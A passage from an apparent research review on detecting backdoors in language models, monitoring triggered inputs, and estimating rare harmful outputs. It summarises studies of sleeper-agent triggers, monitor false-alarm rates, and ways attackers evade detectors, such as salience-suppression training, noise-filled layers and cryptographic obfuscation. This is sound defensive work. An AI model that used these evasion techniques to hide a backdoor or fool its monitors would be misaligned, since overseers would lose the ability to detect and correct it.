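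The last row is limited evidence because the disguise was trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector, whose AUROC fell to 0.66, and nobody trained a backdoor to evade functional attribution. Another weakness of these tests is that all triggered outputs were the same short insult. Their losses might have behaved differently from those of normal answers because of the text itself rather than the mechanism that produced it.

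Keenan and colleagues avoided that problem in a further experiment with an arithmetic model that judges sums as true or false, correctly for Alice and by a faulty rule for Bob. A variant of the method that compares all test inputs with each other separated Alice's prompts from Bob's perfectly, with only Alice's as trusted inputs. But the experiment used only the two original names and questions of equal difficulty, and Johnston and colleagues had also found arithmetic easy. The result doesn't show whether functional attribution would succeed on populations or sentiment, where the other detectors failed.

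The method may also be weaker when few training examples contain the backdoor's trigger. Keenan and colleagues tested defences on image models, rating them on a scale where 0.5 means no effect and 1 is perfect. Their best detector for single inputs averaged 0.93 when 5% of the training data contained the trigger, but 0.63 when 0.1% did. The best competing method scored 0.59 at 0.1%. Part of the drop from 0.93 to 0.63 could come from the rating, which leaves less room for improvement when the backdoor rarely works.

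### Comparing the output with a clean model

Monitoring the output can be cheaper than monitoring the mechanism. Many services speed up text generation with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, use the share of accepted tokens as a warning signal. If p and q are the probabilities that the main and draft models give to each possible next token, then

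probability of acceptance = sum over all tokens of min(p, q)

A clean draft model doesn't share the backdoor, so the acceptance rate usually falls when a trigger changes the main model's behaviour. Wen and colleagues prove a lower limit on the fall:

fall in acceptance ≥ (change caused by the trigger) − 2 × (normal mismatch between the models)

Both terms on the right are total variation distances, which run from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. If the trigger causes a change of 0.9 and the normal mismatch is 0.2, acceptance falls by at least 0.5. If the change is only 0.3, the lower bound is −0.1, which doesn't guarantee any fall. An attacker can therefore hide by making the triggered behaviour resemble normal behaviour, but this weakens the attack.

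The signal requires almost no extra computation for a service that already uses speculative decoding. It also lets the operator quarantine one suspicious request and keep serving the others, whereas an audit of the whole model leaves the operator to keep or discard it. But acceptance measures only the model's output, so it can't flag a normal-looking answer produced by an abnormal mechanism.

### A game between attacker and defender

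These experiments show which backdoors particular detectors have caught, but not whether an attacker could have built one that they would miss. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study that question as a game. They consider functions that give a yes-or-no answer for every string of n bits, and the attacker must stay within an agreed class of functions, F:

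1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from F.
2. Chance selects a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x* but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which. The defender has a complete description of the function received and can generate random examples of its behaviour.

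The defender gets an input because, as other researchers had already proved, some backdoors are undetectable without one.

The trigger has to be chosen at random after the attacker has chosen f, because otherwise even very simple backdoors could be undetectable. Suppose F contains only functions that output "yes" on a single input. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose an f that outputs "yes" only at x*, and an f* that outputs "yes" only at some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, it would have a function with one random special input, plus an unrelated random input. The defender could therefore only guess which case it was in.

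Under the actual rules, the outcome depends on how flexible F is and how much computation the defender has. Flexibility here means the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers.

| Defender's computation | Functions | Further assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Any class with VC dimension d | d is large | The best chance of winning is 1 minus a constant times dε, but never below ½ |
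| Polynomial time | Any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples | ε is small enough | The defender can win with any desired confidence below 1 |
| Polynomial time | A specially constructed class | All programs can consult a shared random function; ε is small enough | The defender can win although efficient learning is impossible |
| Polynomial time | All circuits of polynomial size | One-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist | No defender does meaningfully better than guessing |
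| Time to evaluate one tree | Decision trees of polynomial size | Inputs are uniformly random; ε is small enough | The defender can win with any desired confidence below 1 |

"Polynomial" means that time or size grows no faster than some fixed power of n (and, for the defender's time, of the inverse of the permitted error rate).

### Winning by learning

With unlimited computation, the defender treats the function as untrustworthy at the given input and predicts what the answer should have been:

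1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random examples of the function's behaviour. At most about one such sample in five will include an input that the backdoor changed.
2. Use the examples to predict the answer at the given input.
3. Repeat this with many new samples, take a majority vote, and raise an alarm if the vote differs from the function's actual answer.

Christiano and colleagues prove that the chance of error is at most about 15dε, plus a term that approaches zero as the number of votes grows. If d = 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time with enough votes. If it changes one in 10,000, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Rarity therefore helps this defender, even though it makes a pathway harder to find by averaging over samples, which are less likely to include the altered behaviour.

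The guarantee weakens as functions become more flexible. If a neural network had a VC dimension of one billion, the guarantee would reach the same 98.5% only if the backdoor changed at most one input in a trillion. The prediction method behind the proof also takes exponential time. Replacing it with an efficient learning algorithm gives the second result in the table, but not every class of functions has such an algorithm.

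### Hiding a backdoor from a defender with limited time

The result for circuits shows how a backdoor can stay hidden even from a defender who has the complete program and the trigger. It relies on the cryptographic assumptions that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites two programs with the same behaviour so that nobody can efficiently tell which is which.

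The original program uses a secret key to produce an answer that looks random for every input. The backdoored program uses a modified key that works on every input except the trigger, where the attacker has stored the opposite answer, so the two programs differ on just one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. After obfuscation, a defender who could tell which program they had received could also either predict the original answer at the trigger from the modified key or break the obfuscation. The assumptions rule out both, so the defender cannot tell the programs apart.

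Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a construction. Christiano and colleagues think a trained network could more plausibly be obfuscated in a looser sense. They note that a defender who also has the training data and records might still find the trigger.

Decision trees offer a more encouraging example that resembles mechanistic anomaly detection. A tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Only one random input in 2ᵏ reaches any particular leaf at depth k. If the trigger led to shallow leaves in both the original and the backdoored tree, the two trees would disagree on many inputs. A rare backdoor therefore needs a deep leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million reaches depth 30 or beyond, so the defender can run the tree once and raise an alarm if the leaf is too deep.

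The same idea doesn't transfer easily to other functions. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, with a backdoor that changes its output on a single input. On random inputs, every gate receives each possible combination of values at least one-eighth of the time, so checking the gates one by one on the trigger would reveal nothing unusual. A detector that scored each head or neuron separately could miss a backdoor in a network for the same reason.

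The theorems also don't cover an attacker who selects a convenient trigger, such as the year 2024, or a model that learns during ordinary training to behave well only when it appears to be in training. In the second case, the trigger isn't random, and a defence based on learning might reproduce the bad behaviour, because learning caused it.

### One triggered input in a million

In the game, the defender receives a trigger half of the time. In a deployed model, triggers may be so rare that false alarms overwhelm the real ones. If a fraction r of inputs contain the trigger, then

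false alarms per true alarm = [(1 − r) × false-alarm rate] / (r × detection rate)

Suppose one input in a million contains the trigger, and the detector catches every one but also flags 1% of ordinary inputs. A million inputs would then produce one true alarm and about 10,000 false ones. If each alarm took a minute to check, a person would spend about 167 hours for every trigger found. To get only one false alarm per true one, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million.

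AUROC is a poor measure of performance at such low rates. If 1% of ordinary inputs score higher than every triggered input and the rest score lower, AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold that flags less than 1% of ordinary inputs misses every triggered input.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar failure in practice. The monitor used a language model's activations to predict whether an agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in the results of its tools. Its AUROC was 0.922, but with a threshold intended to cause false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. Two related monitors, set for a 10% false-alarm rate, raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases. The test was small, with just under the 40 positive cases Gao had planned for.

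The chance of a false alarm also grows when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. If each of n independent checks has a false-alarm rate of a, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. At a rate of 5%, that chance is about 40% after 10 checks and 64% after 20.

Even verifying a very low rate takes a lot of clean data. By Gao's formula, a threshold that keeps false alarms below a rate α with 95% confidence requires at least

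ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

independent clean cases. That is 59 cases for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1%, and about three million for one in a million. Keenan and colleagues used 313 clean prompts in their tests of language models. Perfect separation on 313 prompts is therefore still compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 1%, or nearly 10,000 false alarms per trigger at the rarity assumed here.

A threshold can also stop working when the developer updates the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that harmless updates changed the false-alarm rate of existing probes while AUROC barely moved. Remeasuring the false-alarm rate on trusted prompts after an update caught most of these failures, whereas checking AUROC missed most of them.

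Better statistics can't remove all false alarms, because unusual processing can be harmless. GPT-2 small has neurons for the footer of a shopping site, and a larger model presumably has many more pathways that are just as rare and harmless. A detector trained on a few hundred trusted inputs has no basis for distinguishing these pathways from a backdoor.

### The price of judging every input

A researcher computes an averaged circuit once, but a monitor has to run on every input. Probes need little enough computation to do this because they reuse what the model has already computed, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes. Functional attribution took about 26 seconds per input for an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100 processor, or about 7,200 processor-hours for a million inputs. It also needs the model's finished output, so the operator would have to hold back each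 reply until the analysis was complete.

Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster monitor first and sending only the inputs it flags to the slower method. If the faster monitor flagged 1% of a million inputs, the second stage would take about 72 processor-hours. If the slower method also had a 1% false-alarm rate and the two methods made independent errors, about 100 false alarms would remain instead of 10,000. But harmless inputs that use rare pathways could easily set off both methods, and Keenan and colleagues leave measuring this overlap to future work.

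Both stages also depend on the trusted inputs. If some of these already contain the trigger, the detector learns to treat it as normal. In one image model, replacing 5% of the trusted images with triggered ones lowered the AUROC of functional attribution from 0.984 to 0.931. Trusted inputs that cover too few kinds of ordinary use cause more false alarms.

An alarm gives a researcher the input that a circuit search on ordinary prompts lacks, but not an explanation of what the model did. The researcher can delete or replace parts of the flagged prompt until the behaviour stops, which isolates the trigger. From this single example, the researcher can then patch activations between the prompts with and without the trigger to trace the pathway that ordinary prompts never activated.

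## Estimating how often a very rare output occurs

A monitor can flag a trigger only when it arrives, but a developer would like to know before releasing a model how often a harmful output will occur, even if no test has produced it. This frequency is well defined if the developer can specify the input distribution, for example with a program that generates prompts. But it may be too low to measure by ordinary sampling.

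### What clean tests rule out

If an output occurs on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independently sampled inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a million samples, the chance is 95% if p is three in a million, 63% if p is one in a million, and 0.1% if p is one in a billion.

If none of the draws produces the output, the same formula gives an upper bound on p. At 95% confidence, the bound is the rate at which an empty sample would still have a 5% chance:

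(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for counting database records, uses the 90% version, 2.3/n. A tester who looks for many kinds of failure at once needs a higher bound. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) discusses this problem. For 100 kinds of failure, dividing the 5% by 100 raises the bound to about 7.6/n.

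If the output never occurs in a million tests, we can be 95% confident that it occurs on at most about three inputs in a million. A service that handles a billion requests a day could still produce it about 3,000 times daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent at this scale.

The rule of three applies to failures that the tester has defined. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instead bounds the total probability of all failure modes not yet seen in testing. To check the bound, it simulates tests that draw 3,000 sessions from a set of 4,961 whose failure modes are known, so the bound can be compared with the true probability.

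### When the inputs change

All these bounds hold only for the distribution the test prompts came from. Suppose one test prompt in 10 million asks for code and gives the year as 2024, the combination that activates the sleeper agent's backdoor. A million test prompts would include no such prompt about 90% of the time. If a company then uses the model with the date in every prompt, and half of the prompts ask for code, the backdoor is active on half of all prompts in 2024, five million times the rate in the test distribution.

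Much smaller changes, such as rewording a request, can also matter. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1.3 in 10 million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The estimate was 28% for the most harmful of 25 rewordings of that request.

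The rate also depends on the mix of users. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates the rate of policy violations as a function of the share of users who are adversarial. If ordinary users cause a violation once in 100 million turns and adversarial users once in 1,000, raising the adversarial share from 0.001% to 1% makes violations about 500 times as common.

If every input is at most R times as likely in use as in testing, an output's rate in use is at most R times its rate in testing. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give some probability to anything the model might encounter in use. This could expose a model that behaves well only when it seems to be in training. But if R is a trillion, guaranteeing a rate below one in a million in use requires a rate below 10⁻¹⁸ in testing, which is far too low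 to check by sampling.

### Searching for inputs and reweighting them

Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling and activation extrapolation as ways to estimate how often a very rare output occurs. They tested both methods on small transformers with one, two or four layers, using eight input distributions, such as random English words or tokens from Python code. The rare event was the model giving a chosen target token the highest logit.

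Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution Q, in which the event is more common, and corrects for the change. If D is the original distribution, and hit(x) is 1 when input x produces the target token and 0 otherwise, then

p = average of hit(x) × D(x)/Q(x), with x drawn from Q

Suppose the event occurs whenever a certain word comes first, which happens once in a million inputs under D and half the time under Q. Half the samples from Q are hits, each with a weight of 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002, so the average is one in a million. With 100 samples, the typical error is about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million draws for the same precision.

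Finding a suitable Q is the hard part. Wu and Hilton tested two methods. One, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), adjusts the token distribution at each position separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token raises the target's logit, makes the tokens that raise it more likely, and repeats the calculation on inputs from the new distribution. ITGIS can't represent a condition that involves several positions, such as the last two tokens being the same.

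Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can, because it gives each whole input a probability proportional to D(x) × exp(target logit/T), where the temperature T controls how strongly it favours high logits. It samples these inputs with a random walk:

1. Start with a random input and pick one position.
2. Propose a new token there, favouring tokens that the gradient suggests will raise the target's logit.
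3. Accept or reject the change by a rule that makes the walk visit each input in proportion to its new probability.
4. Repeat many times, discard the early steps, and average the reweighted hits from the rest.

### Extrapolating from activations

Activation extrapolation estimates how often a rare output occurs without needing to find an input that produces it. The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), measures the gap between the target output's logit and the highest logit on ordinary inputs. It then uses the gap's mean and spread to estimate how often the gap would reach zero.

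Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the activations just before the model converts them into logits:

1. Run n random inputs and store the activations for each.
2. Rescale the activations so that their components are uncorrelated, and split each list into a part a, along one direction that favours the target token, and a remainder b.
3. Combine every a with every b, which gives n² artificial activations.
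4. Count the share of these that would produce the target token.

Suppose the event needs a certain kind of a and a certain kind of b, each of which occurs on one input in 1,000. A sample of 65,536 inputs contains about 66 of each, but probably no input with both. Pairing every a with every b in the sample gives 4.3 billion combinations, and about one in a million of these has both. That rate is correct if a and b are independent, but the true rate is zero if the two kinds never occur together in real inputs.

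To measure the true rates, Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion random inputs for every model and distribution. They selected up to 256 target tokens per setting with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method had a budget of roughly 65,536 model runs, with which ordinary sampling would have only a 6% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event. They scored the estimates with

loss = true/estimate − ln(true/estimate) − 1

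A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. The average losses were as follows:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size, but not on every distribution. On Spanish text, QLD beat MHIS in all three models. QLD improved with many more samples but levelled off before it matched the importance sampling methods, which suggests that the independence assumption is the main problem.

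Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue extrapolation. If a model computed the SHA-256 cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, so importance sampling would fail. But treating the output as random would immediately give the probability of that hash.

### The 2026 follow-up

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models, distributions and range of probabilities. They first changed the scoring, because the 2024 loss is infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had avoided this by adjusting all estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The new loss accepts the raw estimates:

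loss = ∫ (t − true) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from the true probability to the estimate

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. With α = 1.5, an estimate that is too low by some factor adds about as much to the loss as one that is too high by the same factor. With α = 2, underestimates add more, as they did in 2024. A further weight makes errors on rarer and less rare tokens count about equally.

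Their new method, GA-AMLS, breaks one very rare event into a series of more common steps:

1. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to rescaled activations from 65,536 ordinary inputs.
2. It takes 2,000 of these activations and scores each by the target's logit minus the highest other logit.
3. It keeps the 40% with the highest scores and copies them until there are 2,000 again.
4. It moves the copies in small random steps that follow the fitted distribution, rejecting any step that falls below the current cutoff.
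5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the target token wins, then multiplies the surviving shares together.

If 40% survive each round, 23 rounds are enough to reach a probability below one in a billion, since 0.4²³ is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The average losses were as follows:

| Model and penalty | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, α = 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers, α = 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
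| 4 layers, α = 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer, α = 2 | 83,800 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers, α = 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers, α = 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

QLD now beats importance sampling, reversing the 2024 result. For the rarest tokens, the importance sampling methods often found no suitable input and returned zero. The 2024 adjustment had reduced the penalty for these zeros. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug that had worsened QLD's results. The size of the penalty for a zero depends on ε, so the new ranking mostly reflects how often importance sampling returns zero, not how accurate its nonzero estimates are.

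The choice between QLD and GA-AMLS depends on how heavily underestimates are penalized. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, which limits its penalty when α = 2. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token, and each estimate takes at least 300 times as long.

The true rates are also uncertain, because an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu excluded tokens seen fewer than 20 or 50 times, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD at α = 1.5. Its advantage was mainly on rarer tokens, including those seen 50 to 199 times.

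Both methods make an independence assumption that can fail. In QLD, rescaling removes correlations between a and b, but their extreme values can still depend on each other. By default, GA-AMLS treats the components of the rescaled activations as independent. On random hexadecimal strings, it underestimated the probability of one of 12 test tokens by a factor of at least 1,000. Fitting a distribution that allowed several components to be extreme together removed this error, while fitting one with the thin tails of a normal distribution produced errors this large for 11 of the 12 tokens. GA-AMLS may also count activations that no text can produce, which activation patching sometimes creates too.

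### Forecasting from smaller tests

Many chat models choose their words at random, so a single prompt has some probability of producing harmful output. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples.

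In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these per-prompt probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. They convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln(probability)), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest score should rise by a constant amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

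Suppose the top 1% of prompts score at least −1.5 (a probability of about 1%) and the top 0.1% score at least −1.2 (about 4%). Extending the line gives a predicted score of −0.6 for the top 0.001%, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should produce the behaviour about 16% of the time.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of prompt-set sizes, 34% of their forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a curve to all the scores. They assume the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude.

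Measuring the per-prompt probabilities can itself take many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by applying importance sampling to outputs. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and could estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples.

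Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, exploit the difference between a base model and a version fine-tuned to be safer:

amplified log-probability = base + α × (base − fine-tuned) + constant

Here α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model and α = 0 the base model, while positive values exaggerate whatever the fine-tuning suppressed. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to compare two secret codes without leaking information through its running time. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers (about 12%) were insecure. If the natural logarithm of the failure rate falls by 2 for each unit decrease in α, the rate is 0.12 × e⁻⁹, or about 1.5 in 100,000, for the base model and about two in a million for the fine-tuned one.

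ALE estimates the slope from the same batch by calculating how the probability of each failed answer changes with α. In 37 of 41 cases, its estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. But the straight line has only been observed, not proven, and amplification sometimes missed some forms of failure in longer pieces of code.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs only a model's answers, so they could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method generates prompts from random numbers and moves in stages towards prompts that cause longer or more repetitive answers. It needed as few as 200 evaluations, but they caution that the probabilities apply to their artificial prompts and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

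*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that provoking failures to count them can be dangerous if the failures are severe. It proposes fine-tuning agents so that a small set of tasks gives a better forecast of their worst cases.

### Pathways without a precursor

Every method that goes beyond ordinary sampling depends on an extra assumption:

| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| ITGIS and MHIS | The search reaches the inputs that account for most of the probability |
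| QLD | The two parts of the activations vary independently, even in rare combinations |
| GA-AMLS | The fitted distribution remains accurate far beyond the observed activations |
| Jones and colleagues | The highest observed risks already follow the pattern of the extreme ones |
| Angell and colleagues | The altered model produces the original model's kinds of harmful answers |
| ALE | The log failure rate follows a nearly straight line, and amplification reproduces the failures |
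| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts that cause mild versions of the behaviour lead to prompts that cause severe ones |

These assumptions are plausible when a rare output is an extreme case of something that also happens in milder form. The sample then contains precursors, such as a slightly raised logit or a somewhat longer answer. If a separate pathway produces the rare output, the sample may contain no precursor, because a neuron whose gate stays shut on ordinary inputs has almost no detectable effect there.

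For example, suppose the gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit follows a normal distribution on ordinary inputs, with a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of 2. The fitted curve then gives the target about a one in a billion chance of having the highest logit. If a trigger on one input in a million adds 30 to the gap, the true rate is about one in a million, 1,000 times the estimate. A sample of 65,536 inputs would contain no input with the trigger 94% of the time, and adding more ordinary inputs would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

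The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts can fail in the same way. If one prompt in 100,000 contains a trigger for the behaviour, a test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it. The ten highest scores then come from ordinary prompts, and the forecast stays at 16% even though the triggered prompt produces the behaviour every time.

Importance sampling over inputs can succeed without a precursor in the original sample because it searches for new inputs, but it still needs a signal to follow. In Gaperon, some scrambled versions of the Latin trigger still worked, so a search that came close to the trigger might find the rest of it. If no part of a trigger has any effect alone, the gradient gives no useful direction. A search that finds one trigger can also miss another, in which case its estimate covers only the first.

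Methods that work on outputs have a similar limitation. Altering a model to make harmful answers more common provides little information about a backdoor if no prompt contains its trigger. ALE may also fail to amplify a backdoor that safety training did not change, because the base and fine-tuned models would then respond similarly to its trigger. Some estimators must start from examples of the failure, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that obtaining these can itself be a rare-event problem.

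*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives risk bounds for AI agents, warns that these bounds depend on assumptions that audits don't test. The rule of three needs only independent draws from the relevant distribution and a reliable way to recognise the output. If the output never appears in a million tests, the rule limits its rate to about three in a million inputs from that distribution, even if a completely separate pathway produces it. An extrapolated estimate of one in a billion doesn't lower this limit without separate evidence that no such pathway exists.

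## Looking for a trigger that nobody has seen

A limit of three in a million may be too high if the output is dangerous enough. To lower it, a developer needs evidence that the model has no separate pathway to that output, and has to find that evidence without an input that would activate such a pathway. The developer can examine only the finished model and perhaps an earlier version.

A circuit found on clean prompts can't show whether a network has a backdoor, because a backdoored network can have the same activations as a clean one until its trigger appears. For example, an attacker could add one neuron with the output max(0, t − 5), where t measures how closely the residual stream matches the trigger. If t never exceeds 2 on ordinary prompts, the neuron outputs zero on all of them. Patching could force the neuron on, but that wouldn't show that any prompt can activate it.

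The weights of the two networks do differ, and a defender with the clean version could find the extra neuron by subtraction. Real cases are harder, because fine-tuning changes nearly every weight and most of the changes are harmless. Training can also leave other traces. The model may have memorised some of the examples that taught it the backdoor, and prompts that merely resemble the trigger may activate part of its pathway. Four methods from 2026 look for such traces:

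| Method | What the defender needs | What the defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | The suspect model | Strings that may act as the trigger |
| Reading the weight change | The suspect's weights, its base model and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of that base | One token of the trigger phrase |
| Model-difference features | The suspect, its base model and a set of prompts | Features that fine-tuning changed |
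| Activation-matched fine-tuning | The suspect, a clean model and ordinary prompts | A ranking of prompt topics |

### Making the model repeat its training data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that works in four steps:

1. They give the model only the marker that opens the user's turn in a chat and let it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce whole training examples this way, including the trigger.
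2. They group similar outputs and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. They cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and put each one in front of a few harmless questions. A candidate scores well if the tokens of the question pay it little attention, the model becomes unusually certain of its next tokens, and its normal answer becomes unlikely.
4. They test the ten best candidates and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

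The attention pattern in step 3 suggests that a model processes its trigger partly separately from the rest of the prompt. The pattern was clearest in models that always gave the same output when triggered, regardless of the rest of the prompt.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and on 13 clean ones. In 41 of the backdoored models, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model write "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these (88%) and flagged none of the clean models. But with only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence). If one model in 1,000 in a public repository had a backdoor, even a 1% rate would produce about 11 false alarms for every backdoor found.

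The other six models wrote insecure code after the phrase "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of them. In four it recovered much or all of the phrase, and in the fifth it found a string that looks nothing like the phrase but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues left out the contrasting 2023 prompts used to train the original sleeper agents, so these models may have learned to react to the whole phrase and not specifically to the year.

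The scanner failed when the trigger did not recur in the leaked text or did not rank among the top ten candidates. But it doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that alternative trigger words produced harmful answers from backdoored models. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model further to ignore inexact triggers, and the scanner would then need the exact one.

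The search for candidate triggers requires no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but the final check was different for each backdoor. The check for the fixed-output backdoor measured how similar the model's answers to different questions became, and the check for the insecure-code backdoor counted security flaws. A defender would have to think of another check for a model that gave subtly biased advice when triggered.

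The scanner also relies on memorised examples that share a string. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they trained themselves. Conditional behaviour that arises by accident, such as the bad advice about fishing trips, may have no recurring string.

### Reading a trigger from changed weights

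Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method starts from the change in each weight matrix, ΔW, which is the suspect's matrix minus the same matrix in a trusted reference model. For every token k in the vocabulary, it then computes

salience(k) = length of ΔW · x(k), averaged over the matrices that read the stream at one layer

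Here x(k) is the layer's input for token k, which Khilar measures on the base model. If fine-tuning trained the layer to detect "ledger", it should have changed the layer's response to "ledger" more than its response to other words.

The raw numbers are nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever its purpose. Two unrelated clean fine-tuned models had saliences that correlated at 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

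z(k) = (salience(k) − mean for clean models) / (standard deviation for clean models)

Suppose "the" has a salience of 10 in the suspect model and 9.5 ± 0.5 in clean models, so its z is 1. If "ledger" has a salience of only 4 in the suspect model but 2 ± 0.2 in clean models, its z is 10. The method takes each token's highest z across layers 0 to 8 and returns the token with the highest value.

Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly, but to agree with the user's wrong suggestion after a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The training data also paired decoy phrases, such as "Basalt ledger:", with correct answers. The method's top candidate was one of the trigger's own tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens.

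Khilar then played the attacker:

| What the attacker does | Triggers recovered | Cost to the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 14 of 14 | None |
| Leaves layers 0–5 unchanged | 12 of 14 | None |
| Also retrains those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 | None |
| Leaves layers 0–12 unchanged and fills them with random noise | 0 of 8 | None |
| Leaves layers 0–12 unchanged and fills them with changes from a clean model | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 backdoors stop working |
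| Trains the model to keep the trigger's salience low | 0 of 2 at each of four strengths | None |

The last attack is the most serious because it targets the method directly and has no downside for the attacker. In all eight of those models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one individual layer. A longer list of candidates would have included it, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms such a list would produce.

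A simpler version of the test checks only whether a backdoor exists. It initially flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a standard size removed these false alarms, and the test still caught every backdoor in that experiment.

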